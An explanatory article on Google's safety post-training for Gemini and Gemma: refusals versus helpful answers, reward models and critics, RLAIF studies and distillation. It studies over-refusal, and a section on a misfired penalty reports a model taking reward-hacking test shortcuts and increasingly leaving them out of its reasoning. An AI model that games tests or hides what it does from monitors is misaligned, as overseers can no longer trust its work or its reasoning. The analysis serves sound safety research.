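An earlier version of Bard, as Google's Gemini chatbot was then called, ran on the PaLM 2 model and did as the user asked. It suggested a headline about "debunking the myth of a round planet", a map, a paragraph about a disc surrounded by a wall of ice, and an invitation to join a community of truth seekers. It also explained how these elements would persuade visitors, saying for example that the map could help convince them and that scientific terms would make the text seem more credible. It ended by advising the user to support the claims with evidence.

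The later chatbot, which used Gemini Pro, declined to write the page. It called the project "ethically questionable and highly problematic", said that science had disproved the idea, and warned that misinformation can damage trust in established knowledge. It suggested that users who wanted to explore the subject consult reliable sources such as NASA and question their own assumptions. It also suggested that users writing satire or fiction make that obvious through exaggeration, humour and disclaimers.

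The Gemini team labels the second response "safer and more helpful". The "safer" label is easy to understand, because Bard had presented a falsehood as true and explained how to make people believe it, while Google's guidelines for Gemini 1.0 favoured neutral answers that rely on authoritative, consensus facts. But Bard's response served another of Google's aims better, because it gave the user what they had asked for.

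It is less clear that the request violated a safety policy. The only area listed in the revised version that could plausibly cover it is "malicious content", which is undefined. The current rules for the Gemini app are more specific. They prohibit false information that could cause "significant, real-world harm" to someone's health, safety or finances, and Google says it also considers context, including artistic and educational uses. A page about a flat Earth would rarely meet that standard, although one with false advice about cancer treatment could.

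The label "more helpful" is also questionable. The second response does more than a bare refusal because it gives reasons and alternatives. The Gemini team notes that "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy" is harmless but doesn't help anyone. But a satirist would get advice about disclaimers without getting the page itself. A teacher who wanted a convincing fake for a lesson on misinformation would get even less, since none of the suggestions fits that purpose.

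Google later published guidance that suggests a different answer. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported on the company's new principles that July. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* now states that responses should not make assumptions about users' intentions or "pass judgment" on their views. In one of its examples, a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should warmly explain why the claim is untrue and give the facts, but also say that some people believe it and present some of their popular arguments. By that standard, calling the user's project ethically questionable was at least a mistake of tone.

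The two requests do differ, because someone who asks for arguments about the moon landing will read the correction alongside them, whereas visitors to the flat-Earth site would see only the finished page. The user also said that it should feel credible, which fits deception better than obvious parody. That is a reason not to write a polished, unmarked page without knowing its purpose, but a weaker reason to write no page at all. The chatbot could have drafted an openly satirical version and asked whether the user wanted that.

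OpenAI has trained models to look for such partial solutions. Yuan and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects when a model is trained only on whether to refuse. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The researchers propose judging whether the response is safe and making it as helpful as possible within that limit. They fine-tune a model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives.

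During the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. With invented numbers for the landing page, an unmarked, persuasive version might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a combined score of 0.45. A bare refusal would score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a combined score of 0.1. An openly satirical page might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives the highest combined score, 0.7. But if the reviewers considered any flat-Earth page a serious violation, both pages would score 0 for safety, and the refusal would have the highest combined score.

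OpenAI tested the idea by training two versions of a model that differed only in their approach to safety. It used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and generated four responses to each. The version trained on safe partial answers responded more safely to ambiguous requests and about as safely to clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. OpenAI also reports that this version was substantially more helpful. A developer can therefore sometimes improve safety and helpfulness together, which is hard if every example is either full compliance or a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

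Google chose the flat-Earth response to illustrate its progress, so it may not be typical of the training data. It also came from a finished chatbot, and the Gemini team does not say whether a model-written example taught the chatbot to answer that way. Still, the response has a lecture and some general advice in place of the false claims, as one would expect from revising answers mainly to remove harm.

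### Repairing needless refusals

For the Gemini 2.5 generation, Google revised responses that broke a safety policy and refusals where a helpful answer within the policies existed. It did so using human intervention and several data generation recipes, which were still "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI.

The description is shorter than the one for Gemini 1.0 and doesn't mention different constitutions or choosing between candidates. The team may have dropped these steps or not described them. The description also doesn't explain how people and models divided the work. People might have corrected what the models wrote or handled separate cases, such as those that were difficult for the models.

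A model can fix some policy violations by deleting text, but to fix a refusal it has to write new text. For example, if an answer about cleaning products contains instructions for making a toxic gas, the model can delete them and keep the safety warning. If the answer is only "I can't help with that", the model has to write the warning itself, and it could get the chemistry wrong or include too much detail. The new answer therefore needs a check for accuracy and policy compliance.

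A human or automated reviewer also has to decide whether the refusal was unnecessary. This is easy for the cleaning question, but for the flat-Earth page it depends on how the reviewer reads the policy. A strict reviewer would keep the refusal in the training data as a good example, while a more permissive one would replace it with a satirical draft, so the reviewer's reading would affect which requests the model learns to refuse.

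Developers can word principles to discourage caution. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues noticed that overtrained models became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies. They rewrote some of the principles for comparing responses, including one that was changed to discourage choices that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Behaviour seemed to improve, though they gave no figures for the effect. A constitution for repairing refusals could similarly have the model check whether the response ignored a user's legitimate need.

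If the training data contains many refusals turned into answers and few justified refusals, the model may start to answer requests that it should decline. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, models refused fewer harmless requests but also fewer harmful ones. The Gemini 2.5 team ran automated tests of safety and other qualities to catch such side effects, and typically refined the process over successive versions of the model. It did not publish how many revised responses replaced violations and how many replaced refusals.

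## Who rates the responses: people, reward models and model graders

Reinforcement learning produces far more responses than people could read, so Google relies on models to score them, though their scores can still be based on human judgement.

### Preferences, reward models and graders

A reward model learns from people's recorded choices between responses to predict which response they would choose. A model grader, such as Google's critic, follows written instructions instead, so people set the standard without judging any responses.

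Developers can also combine these arrangements by having a model pick the better response in each pair and then training a reward model on its choices. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The resulting reward model works like one trained on human preferences, so a reader can't tell from the term "reward model" whether people or a model rated the responses.

Preferences and grades also carry different information. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If seven out of ten raters prefer a useful warning to a flat refusal, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit just as well as 100.85 and 100. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore learns which response is better, not whether either is acceptable. If both responses explain how to make a toxic gas, one still ranks higher, whereas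 a grader with a written standard can fail both.

### Safety ratings for Gemini 1.0

The Gemini 1.0 team added its preference data on harm-inducing queries to the training mixture for its overall reward model. *Gemini* describes this as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the raters were presumably people. The account of the safety work doesn't include the raters' instructions or the number of comparisons they made.

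A reward model trained on too few safety comparisons could predict nearly all of its raters' choices and still misjudge dangerous answers, while too many might lead it to score cautious answers too highly on ordinary requests. The team tried different mixtures on smaller models, looking for a balance between helpfulness and harm, and found that the results carried over well to larger models.

The first version of *Gemini* describes the reward model as "multi-headed", which normally means that one network produces several separate scores. The team trained the reward model using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, but didn't publish the weights.

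An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Three responses to the cleaning question each receive scores between 0 and 1 for factuality, helpfulness and safety. The weights add up to 1, with factuality fixed at 0.2 and the rest divided between helpfulness and safety. The last three columns show each response's weighted total for three different safety weights. The example assumes that this total guides the training.

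| Response | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making the gas | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | **0.88** | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Careful warning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | **0.79** | 0.75 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.55 | **0.91** |

With a safety weight of 0.3, for example, the warning scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. The warning scores highest when the safety weight is between about 0.18 and 0.54. The dangerous instructions score highest below that range, and the refusal scores highest above it.

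Better training data could also prevent needless refusals. The warning's safety score is only 0.7, perhaps because it mentions a toxic gas. If better data raised that score to 0.95, the warning would beat the refusal up to a safety weight of 0.72. Lowering the weight alone would make it easier for dangerous answers to win on other questions. Adding the scores has this weakness because great helpfulness can make up for a complete lack of safety. OpenAI's method prevents this by multiplying the two scores.

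The Gemini team also found it critical to balance the reward model's training data between examples that favoured "I cannot help with that" for safety reasons and examples that favoured a helpful response. If refusals won every comparison that mentioned chemicals, the reward model could learn to score refusal wording highly without learning what makes a request dangerous. Scoring that way would give the wrong result on comparisons where the helpful response is preferred.

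### Human and critic feedback in Gemini 2.5

For the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, Google used "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL\*F. The reward combines scores from a "Data Reward Model", which learns from human preferences, and a critic, which *Gemini 2.5* defines as "a prompted model that grades responses according to pre-defined rubrics".

To train the reward model, the team starts with a set of prompts, some of which come from interactions between models. It then uses "custom data generation recipes" to obtain a representative sample of model responses. People give feedback on these, often by comparing several responses to the same query. Models may therefore have written both the query and the responses, but people rate the responses, and the only AI ratings are the critic's grades.

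Neither *Gemini* nor *Gemini 2.5* states that AI ratings replaced human safety ratings, and Google lists human preference data among the post-training data for the 2.5 models. The later report adds a description of a second source of reward that doesn't depend on people's ratings. It doesn't specify how much influence each source has, so the critic could have a minor role or decide most cases.

Google also used models more elsewhere in post-training. The Gemini 2.5 team describes using "the model itself" to help with quality control in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It also mentions "model-based generative rewards", which usually means that a model writes an assessment of a response. The team is describing post-training in general and doesn't say how far this applies to safety.

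Google says the critic's advantage is that it needs no additional data and the team can revise its rubric offline. Suppose the trained model starts answering the cleaning question with a lecture about responsible chemical use. To correct this through the reward model, the team would need people to compare lectures with plainer answers, and would then have to retrain the reward model. With a critic, the team could add a sentence to the rubric, grade some saved responses to see whether the lectures now score lower, and use the new rubric in the next training run.

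Google has not published any of the rubrics, named the critic model or reported how often its grades agree with people's. However, it has published a study of how well AI ratings can substitute for human ones.

### Google's comparison of human and AI ratings

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that in the second stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic used AI ratings only for harmlessness and kept human ratings for helpfulness. Anthropic did not directly compare human and AI ratings of the same trait.

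Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made that comparison at Google with PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They tested three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For the harmlessness task, they used conversations from Anthropic in which a person had marked the safer of two replies. They trained one reward model on these human choices and another on choices that PaLM 2 Large, the biggest model in the family, made between the same replies.

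The model's prompt contained instructions, the conversation, both replies and sometimes a few worked examples. It ended with a line that the model had to complete with "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each number, so a label could reflect uncertainty, such as 60% for one reply and 40% for the other.

The researchers also had to correct for the order of the replies, because models, especially smaller ones, tend to favour a particular position. PaLM 2 rated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and they averaged the results. If a reply received 80% when it came first and 50% when it came second, its label would be 65%.

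The reward model then learned to reproduce these labels. If q is the label for reply A and P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, training reduces

−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P).

This quantity is smallest when P equals q, so a label of 65% pushes the two scores towards a difference of about 0.62. The researchers note that this can be seen as distillation, because the reward model learns to imitate another model's judgements.

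Finally, they used each reward model to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small by reinforcement learning. People judged 88% of the responses from the model trained on AI ratings to be harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human ratings and 64% for the starting model. The two kinds of rating worked about equally well for summarization and helpful conversation. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI ratings to the starting model's 71% of the time, and they preferred summaries from the model trained on human ratings to the starting model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%.

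The result for harmlessness is surprising because PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human safety labels only about 69% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Inconsistent human labels may explain the low agreement. Earlier researchers had estimated that human raters agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time on a set of summaries. Lee and colleagues give no such figure for harmlessness, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors.

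Some of the 12-point advantage could come from extra caution. Evaluators marked each response as harmless or harmful, without considering whether it was useful. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank, but a model that refused every request would score very well on it. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI ratings improve the balance between safety and helpfulness.

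More detailed instructions barely improved the grader's agreement with people on harmlessness, raising it from 69.4% to 70.1%. Adding two worked examples to the basic instructions raised it to 72.1%. This suggests that a few graded responses can help more than longer instructions, although the detailed instructions were general advice for raters and not a policy with specific rules. On summaries, where the researchers compared model sizes, agreement was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model and 62.7% for the smallest. Today's models are far more capable than PaLM 2, so a current grader would probably do better.

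Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone. That finding doesn't rule out a benefit from Google's later combination of human and AI feedback, because Gemini's critic grades responses during training and doesn't just supply more labels for the same reward model.

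The study also tested direct RLAIF, which is closer to Gemini's critic. In this method, a model grades each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. The score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. For example, if the grader assigns 50% to a grade of 8, 30% to a 7 and 20% to a 3, the score is 6.7. The researchers then rescaled the score to between −1 and 1.

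A direct grader avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model normally learns from responses written before reinforcement learning begins. As reinforcement learning changes the style of the model being trained, its responses look less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A direct grader works from a prompt and isn't trained on those early responses.

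In a comparison on summaries that used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the rater for both methods, people preferred direct grading to a reward model trained on AI labels 60% of the time. For helpful conversation, people preferred the directly graded model to its starting version 66% of the time, even though the starting version was also the grader. A grader evidently doesn't have to be more capable than the model it trains. The researchers did not try direct grading on the harmlessness task, so these results only indirectly support using a critic in safety training.

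### Where model graders fail

Later research found that AI ratings can improve a model by one measure and make it worse by another. In *HRLAIF* (2024), basic RLAIF increased the share of comparisons a model won, but the share of its responses that satisfied human evaluators fell by 4.58%. The researchers attributed the drop to the AI rater's lower accuracy on certain types of task, which left the reward model poor at judging whether a response was correct. When they made the ratings more reliable on those tasks, satisfaction rose by 2.08%.

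The two measures can differ because a response may be better than the alternative without being good enough. An answer about cleaning products might be preferred for its clear layout and friendly tone but still name the wrong chemicals. A grader that can't detect the error will reward the improvements in style. The average accuracy of AI ratings is therefore less informative than their accuracy on each kind of question.

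A more serious objection is that a grader may approve the same mistakes that other models put into the training data. Using the same grader several times won't necessarily help. If three people each make mistakes independently on 10% of cases, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, but if one model always makes mistakes on the same 10%, the majority of three attempts is still wrong on 10%. Lee and colleagues found that a model's agreement with people even fell when they had it write several explanations for each choice and averaged the resulting preferences.

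They also warned that AI ratings could transfer the rating model's biases to models trained on those ratings, which might then amplify the biases. They recommended that trained human experts remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. This recommendation applies to part of Google's safety policy, which covers harmful medical advice.

The human preferences behind Gemini's reward model are one safeguard against the critic's mistakes, because people are likely to make different ones. If the critic gives a high grade to a response with a regional insult, the reward model may still score it low. But this works only if the rated examples included similar insults and the raters recognised them. It also depends on how much weight the critic's grades have.

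People can also check a grader's decisions directly. The Gemini 2.5 team reviewed responses that its automated safety evaluations had flagged and found that the overwhelming majority were false alarms or not egregious. Those evaluations may not be the same as the critic, but a grader that raised as many false alarms during training would penalise acceptable answers and could push the model towards over-refusal.

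Reviewing only the flagged responses won't reveal violations that the grader missed. Suppose a grader flags 50 out of 1,000 responses and misses 10 violations among the other 950. Checking the 50 would reveal any false alarms but none of the missed violations. Checking 100 unflagged responses at random would find about one of the 10 on average, so a developer needs a large sample to measure rare misses. Google has not described such a check for its critic. It did describe a human check of a different kind of automated data, the machine-translated examples used to train Gemini 1.0. At least three people rated each translation, and the team kept it only if most of them considered it accurate.

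Model graders are also open to reward hacking. For example, a rubric that penalises chemical names could lead to answers too vague to use. Human ratings don't prevent this. In Lee and colleagues' study, models trained on human ratings and models trained on model ratings both wrote longer responses than the starting model, and the extra length may have influenced the people who evaluated them. Both still did better than the starting model after the researchers corrected for length.

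A team can fix such problems faster by revising the critic's rubric than by collecting new preferences. But someone has to notice them first, and until then a model that has learned to satisfy the rubric will get good grades, so the critic's scores are a poor warning sign. Google runs separate evaluations of safety and other qualities throughout RL\*F, which could reveal that helpfulness is falling while the reward is still rising. These evaluations offer less protection if they use a model and instructions similar to the critic's.

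### A training penalty that misfired

One of Google's own training runs shows that a penalty can change what a model reveals without correcting its behaviour. The case concerned shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, rather than content safety. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

Dragan and Popa explain that Google intended the penalty to discourage shortcuts, but it accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. This happened in a small run that was not part of any production model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

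During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in hacking-related terms alone might have made the penalty appear to work.

These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation can relate them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In that case, much of the 61% drop would mean that the model said less about its shortcuts, not that it openly took fewer of them.

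Google also examined a comparable run after removing "thought visibility", presumably so that the part of the system assigning rewards could no longer read the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run, though it comes from a single comparison. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

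Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, according to a benchmark created after Google released the model. This control could make it easier for a model to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning, but the benchmark result doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so.

The danger is somewhat different for content safety. Instructions for making a toxic gas must appear in the answer to be useful to the person who asked, so a grader can look for them there without reading the reasoning. A shortcut, by contrast, may leave no obvious sign in the finished work. Developers may still be tempted to penalise the reasoning, because it can itself contain prohibited material. Google found slightly higher rates of policy violations in the Gemini 2.5 models when their reasoning was visible. Training the model to avoid such material in its reasoning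 might lower that rate, but it could also make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Hiding or filtering the reasoning before users see it would avoid that risk.

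## How Gemma models learn safety behaviour from larger models

Google already has larger models that handle harmful requests roughly as it wants, so it doesn't have to teach each small model about them from scratch. The Gemma team uses larger models to train its own, mainly through distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher).

### Imitation, matching and selection

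In the simplest arrangement, the teacher writes the answers, and the developer needs only that text to train the student. If the teacher responds to the question about cleaning products with a careful warning, that warning becomes a fine-tuning example, and the student learns from it as it would from a human answer.

The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities. Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities contain more information than the finished answer, such as whether the teacher was almost certain to refuse or about equally likely to refuse or give a warning.

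The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities for this kind of distillation, and it helps if both models split text into tokens the same way. Every generation of Gemma has used a Gemini tokenizer or part of one. That would make a Gemini model a convenient teacher, though it doesn't prove that Google used one.

A larger model can also influence a smaller one by evaluating its outputs rather than providing examples to imitate. It can compare two versions of the small model so the team can keep the better one, or score the small model's answers during reinforcement learning, as the critic does for Gemini.

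### How a chance of refusing passes to the student

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula for matching probabilities. If c is the text so far, x a possible next token, T the teacher's probability and S the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ T(x | c) log S(x | c),

where the sum covers all possible next tokens.

Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas, and the model's answer can begin with one of only three words. "I" leads to a refusal, "Never" to a warning about which products not to mix, and "First" to instructions. The starting probabilities below are invented.

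| First word | Teacher | Student before | Student after one adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (refusal) | 70% | 20% | 37% |
| "Never" (warning) | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| "First" (instructions) | 1% | 60% | 38% |

A model calculates a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training with the formula raises or lowers each score in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. If each adjustment equals the gap, the score for "I" in this example rises by 0.50, the score for "First" falls by 0.59, and the loss drops from 1.60 to 1.10. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.65, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

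If the smaller model instead imitated a single answer written by the teacher, and that answer was a refusal, the target would be 100% for "I", and training would make the useful warning less likely along with the instructions. The average target over enough sampled answers would approach 70%, 29% and 1%, but matching the teacher's probabilities provides all three numbers at once.

Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults. The student in this example learns a 1% chance of giving instructions, so it would give them in response to about 1,000 of every 100,000 such requests.

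### Whose text the student learns from

The context c in the formula has to come from some text. In off-policy distillation, that text comes from the teacher or an existing dataset. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token.

The difference matters when the student makes a mistake, such as beginning its answer to a harmful request with "First, take". A safe teacher would rarely write those words, so a dataset of its answers contains almost no examples of how to continue from them. On-policy training covers that situation, and the teacher's probabilities at that point may favour stopping and refusing.

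Developers must also choose how to measure the gap between the two models. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has two directions:

forward: Σ T log(T / S)  reverse: Σ S log(S / T)

The Gemma 2 loss differs from the forward version only by an amount that the student can't change, so reducing one reduces the other. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would score zero on both the forward and reverse versions, but a small student usually can't, so the direction determines which errors it makes. The next table compares two imperfect students with the same teacher as before.

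| | Teacher | Cautious student | Leaky student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | 96% | 55% |
| Warning | 29% | 3% | 25% |
| Instructions | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Forward divergence | | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Reverse divergence | | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The forward version favours the leaky student because it mainly penalises missing something the teacher often does, while the reverse version favours the cautious student because it mainly penalises doing something the teacher almost never does. *PolicyAlign* (2026) recommends the reverse version for safety for this reason. In that method, the teacher has a written policy in its instructions, and the student learns to behave as if it had the policy too. The table also shows that the cautious student has almost stopped giving the useful warning, which is a drawback of the reverse version.

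### What the Gemma reports describe

The team fine-tuned the first Gemma models on a mix of synthetic and human-written prompt-response pairs, all in English. *Gemma* does not identify the model that generated the synthetic pairs or give their share of the total.

The report is more specific about how a larger model helped to choose the data mixture. The team trained a test model on a candidate mixture, then had it and a baseline model answer the same held-out prompts. The team shuffled each pair of answers to offset any position bias and asked a larger, highly capable model which was better. Separate sets of prompts covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The larger model reasoned step by step and used rubrics and constitutions to judge the answers.

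Suppose the team tried mixtures with 2%, 5% and 10% safety examples. The judge might score the 10% version highest on the safety prompts but mark it down elsewhere for refusing ordinary requests. People would still decide how to balance the results, but the judge's rubric would determine what counted as a better answer. The judge's standards could therefore influence the new model even if the judge had generated none of the training data.

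The next stage introduced human judgement by training the reward model on human preferences. A large model then again acted as an automatic rater, comparing the results with baseline models to help tune the reinforcement learning and limit reward hacking.

Gemma 2's training relied more on larger models. The team fine-tuned on real and synthetic prompts, with "responses predominantly synthetically generated by the teacher, that is a larger model". Some prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the team discarded its answers. The team also used on-policy distillation, though the report does not specify the direction of the divergence between teacher and student.

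The Gemma 2 reward model was about ten times the size of the model it trained. If that ratio held for the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, its reward model had roughly 270 billion. The team trained the reward model on "labelled" preferences. The Gemma 2 report does not specify who labelled them, though it calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The two smaller Gemma 2 models also learned from a teacher throughout pre-training, by matching its probabilities, while the 27-billion-parameter model learned from the text alone. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The team published no comparable test of safety. Pre-training text consists mostly of web pages, code and scientific articles, so the students probably learned little about refusing requests at this stage.

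Google DeepMind used distillation to pre-train every Gemma 3 model, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). To limit computation, the team sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000 at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and set the target for all other tokens to zero. Post-training used an improved form of distillation from a "large IT teacher". IT stands for instruction-tuned, so this teacher had already learned to act as an assistant and presumably to decline some requests.

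Alongside distillation, the team used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding and other skills "while minimizing model harmfulness". The team lists three sources of reward: reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers to mathematics problems. Only the reward models could plausibly measure harmfulness, so human judgements probably still influenced Gemma 3's safety behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning could also correct faults that the student had picked up from its teacher.

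The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training in two sentences. The approach was similar to Gemma 3's, with the significant addition of a thinking mode, which lets the model write out its reasoning before answering. The similarity suggests that Gemma 4 also learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher, but the report doesn't mention one. It also doesn't explain whether the model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's reasoning, by reinforcement learning or both.

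### Whether Gemini's safety data reached Gemma

None of the four reports names the teacher used in post-training. For the largest Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, a larger teacher would have to come from outside the Gemma family of the time, and Gemini is the obvious candidate.

The reports also don't state whether the Gemma team reused the adversarial queries that Google generated for Gemini, or the responses that models revised to follow its policies. *Gemma* comes closest, listing data and instruction tuning among the things the team learned about from the Gemini programme. That could mean anything from sharing datasets to sharing advice on building them. The later reports state that Gemma follows Google's safety policies, as Gemini does, but two teams can train for the same policies with different examples.

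Gemini's safety data could have influenced Gemma even if the Gemma team reused none of it. If a Gemini model was the teacher, its answers to harmful requests reflected its own safety training, including any revised responses it was trained on. The Gemma team would still have needed harmful requests to give the teacher, and the reports don't identify the source of those requests.

### Filtering the teacher's output

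Filtering reduces how many of a teacher model's errors the student model trains on. If a teacher generates 500,000 responses and 1% are unsafe, the student would train on 5,000 unsafe responses without a filter. A filter that removes 90% of them would leave 500.

In every generation, the Gemma team has filtered out certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, mistaken self-identification, and duplicates. But in its reports, the team has changed the sentence that introduces this list and the sentence about how it makes its fine-tuned models safe.

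| Model | Data the filter covers | Safety methods named for fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | "When using synthetic data" | None in the passage on mitigations |
| Gemma 2 | "When using synthetic data" | "both SFT and RLHF" |
| Gemma 3 | Post-training data, with no mention of synthetic data | "both SFT and RLHF" |
| Gemma 4 | Same as Gemma 3 | None; "train-time mitigations were also implemented" |

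The later accounts of post-training don't use the word "synthetic", but the Gemma team almost certainly kept using synthetic data after Gemma 2. The later lists still include unsafe "model outputs", which only a model can produce, and Gemma 3 relied more on a teacher than Gemma 1 did. A more likely explanation for the missing word is that the team now describes a single filter for all its data. It had already said that all of Gemma 2's post-training data was filtered.

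The change in the other sentence removes more information. In the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, the team wrote that it used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer models away from undesirable behaviour. The Gemma 4 sentence doesn't name a method. Readers can infer part of the method from the comparison with Gemma 3's post-training, but they can't tell whether reducing harmfulness was still a goal of reinforcement learning.

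The older sentence may not have been very precise either. It is identical in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, but the main account of Gemma 3's post-training describes distillation and reinforcement learning, with no separate stage called supervised fine-tuning. The team may have carried the sentence over without updating it.

All four reports also mention training examples with refusals, but these teach the model to hedge or decline when it doesn't know something, which reduces invented facts. They don't show how the team trained Gemma to refuse harmful requests.

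Even a perfect filter for unsafe text has limits when a student is trained to match a teacher's probabilities. In the toxic gas example, the teacher might write a refusal that passes the filter, but the student's target for the first word would still include the 1% probability of "First". In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text during training, so filtering beforehand can remove prompts but not responses. The Gemma reports don't explain how filtering and distillation fit together.

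Researchers have also found that one model can pass a trait to another through text that shows no visible sign of it, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced the effect with a small Gemma 3 model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

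The effect also occurs with ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The researchers conclude that filtering by content appears insufficient and suggest testing the teacher for unwanted traits.

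This warning applies less strongly to Gemma, whose post-training teachers were larger than their students. The clear evidence comes from teachers and students that started as the same model, and results for different models are mixed. An animal preference is also a much simpler trait than a tendency to give dangerous advice, although Cloud and colleagues transmitted some misaligned behaviour too.

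### How well safety survives distillation

Developers usually check whether a student model has kept its teacher's abilities. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these checks don't cover whether the student also acquired the teacher's safety characteristics. Several recent studies have tested this, two of them with Gemma models.

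Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as a teacher and the 2-billion-parameter one as a student. Both had already had safety training. The training data consisted of harmless instructions, and the loss combined imitation of reference answers with matching of the teacher's probabilities:

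L = (1 − α) L(imitation) + α L(matching), with α = 0.5.

The student's rate of compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when the training examples contained the usual markers for the user's and the model's turns. Without the markers, the rate rose only to 19.2%, but the student also improved much less at following instructions.

Distillation itself may not have been the main cause. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same student on the reference answers, with the markers but no teacher, it complied with 53.2% of the requests. They attribute most of the damage to the format of the student's examples, but their Gemma results only partly fit that explanation. The rate was 18.3% when the student's examples had the markers and the teacher's did not, and the large increase appeared only when both had them.

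A safe teacher is evidently not enough if nothing in the training data calls for it to refuse. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) found a similar problem in a student trained to imitate a medical model's answers. The student gave unsafe responses to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the student before training. The test was small, and the teacher was itself a poor source of safe behaviour because it failed on most of the prompts.

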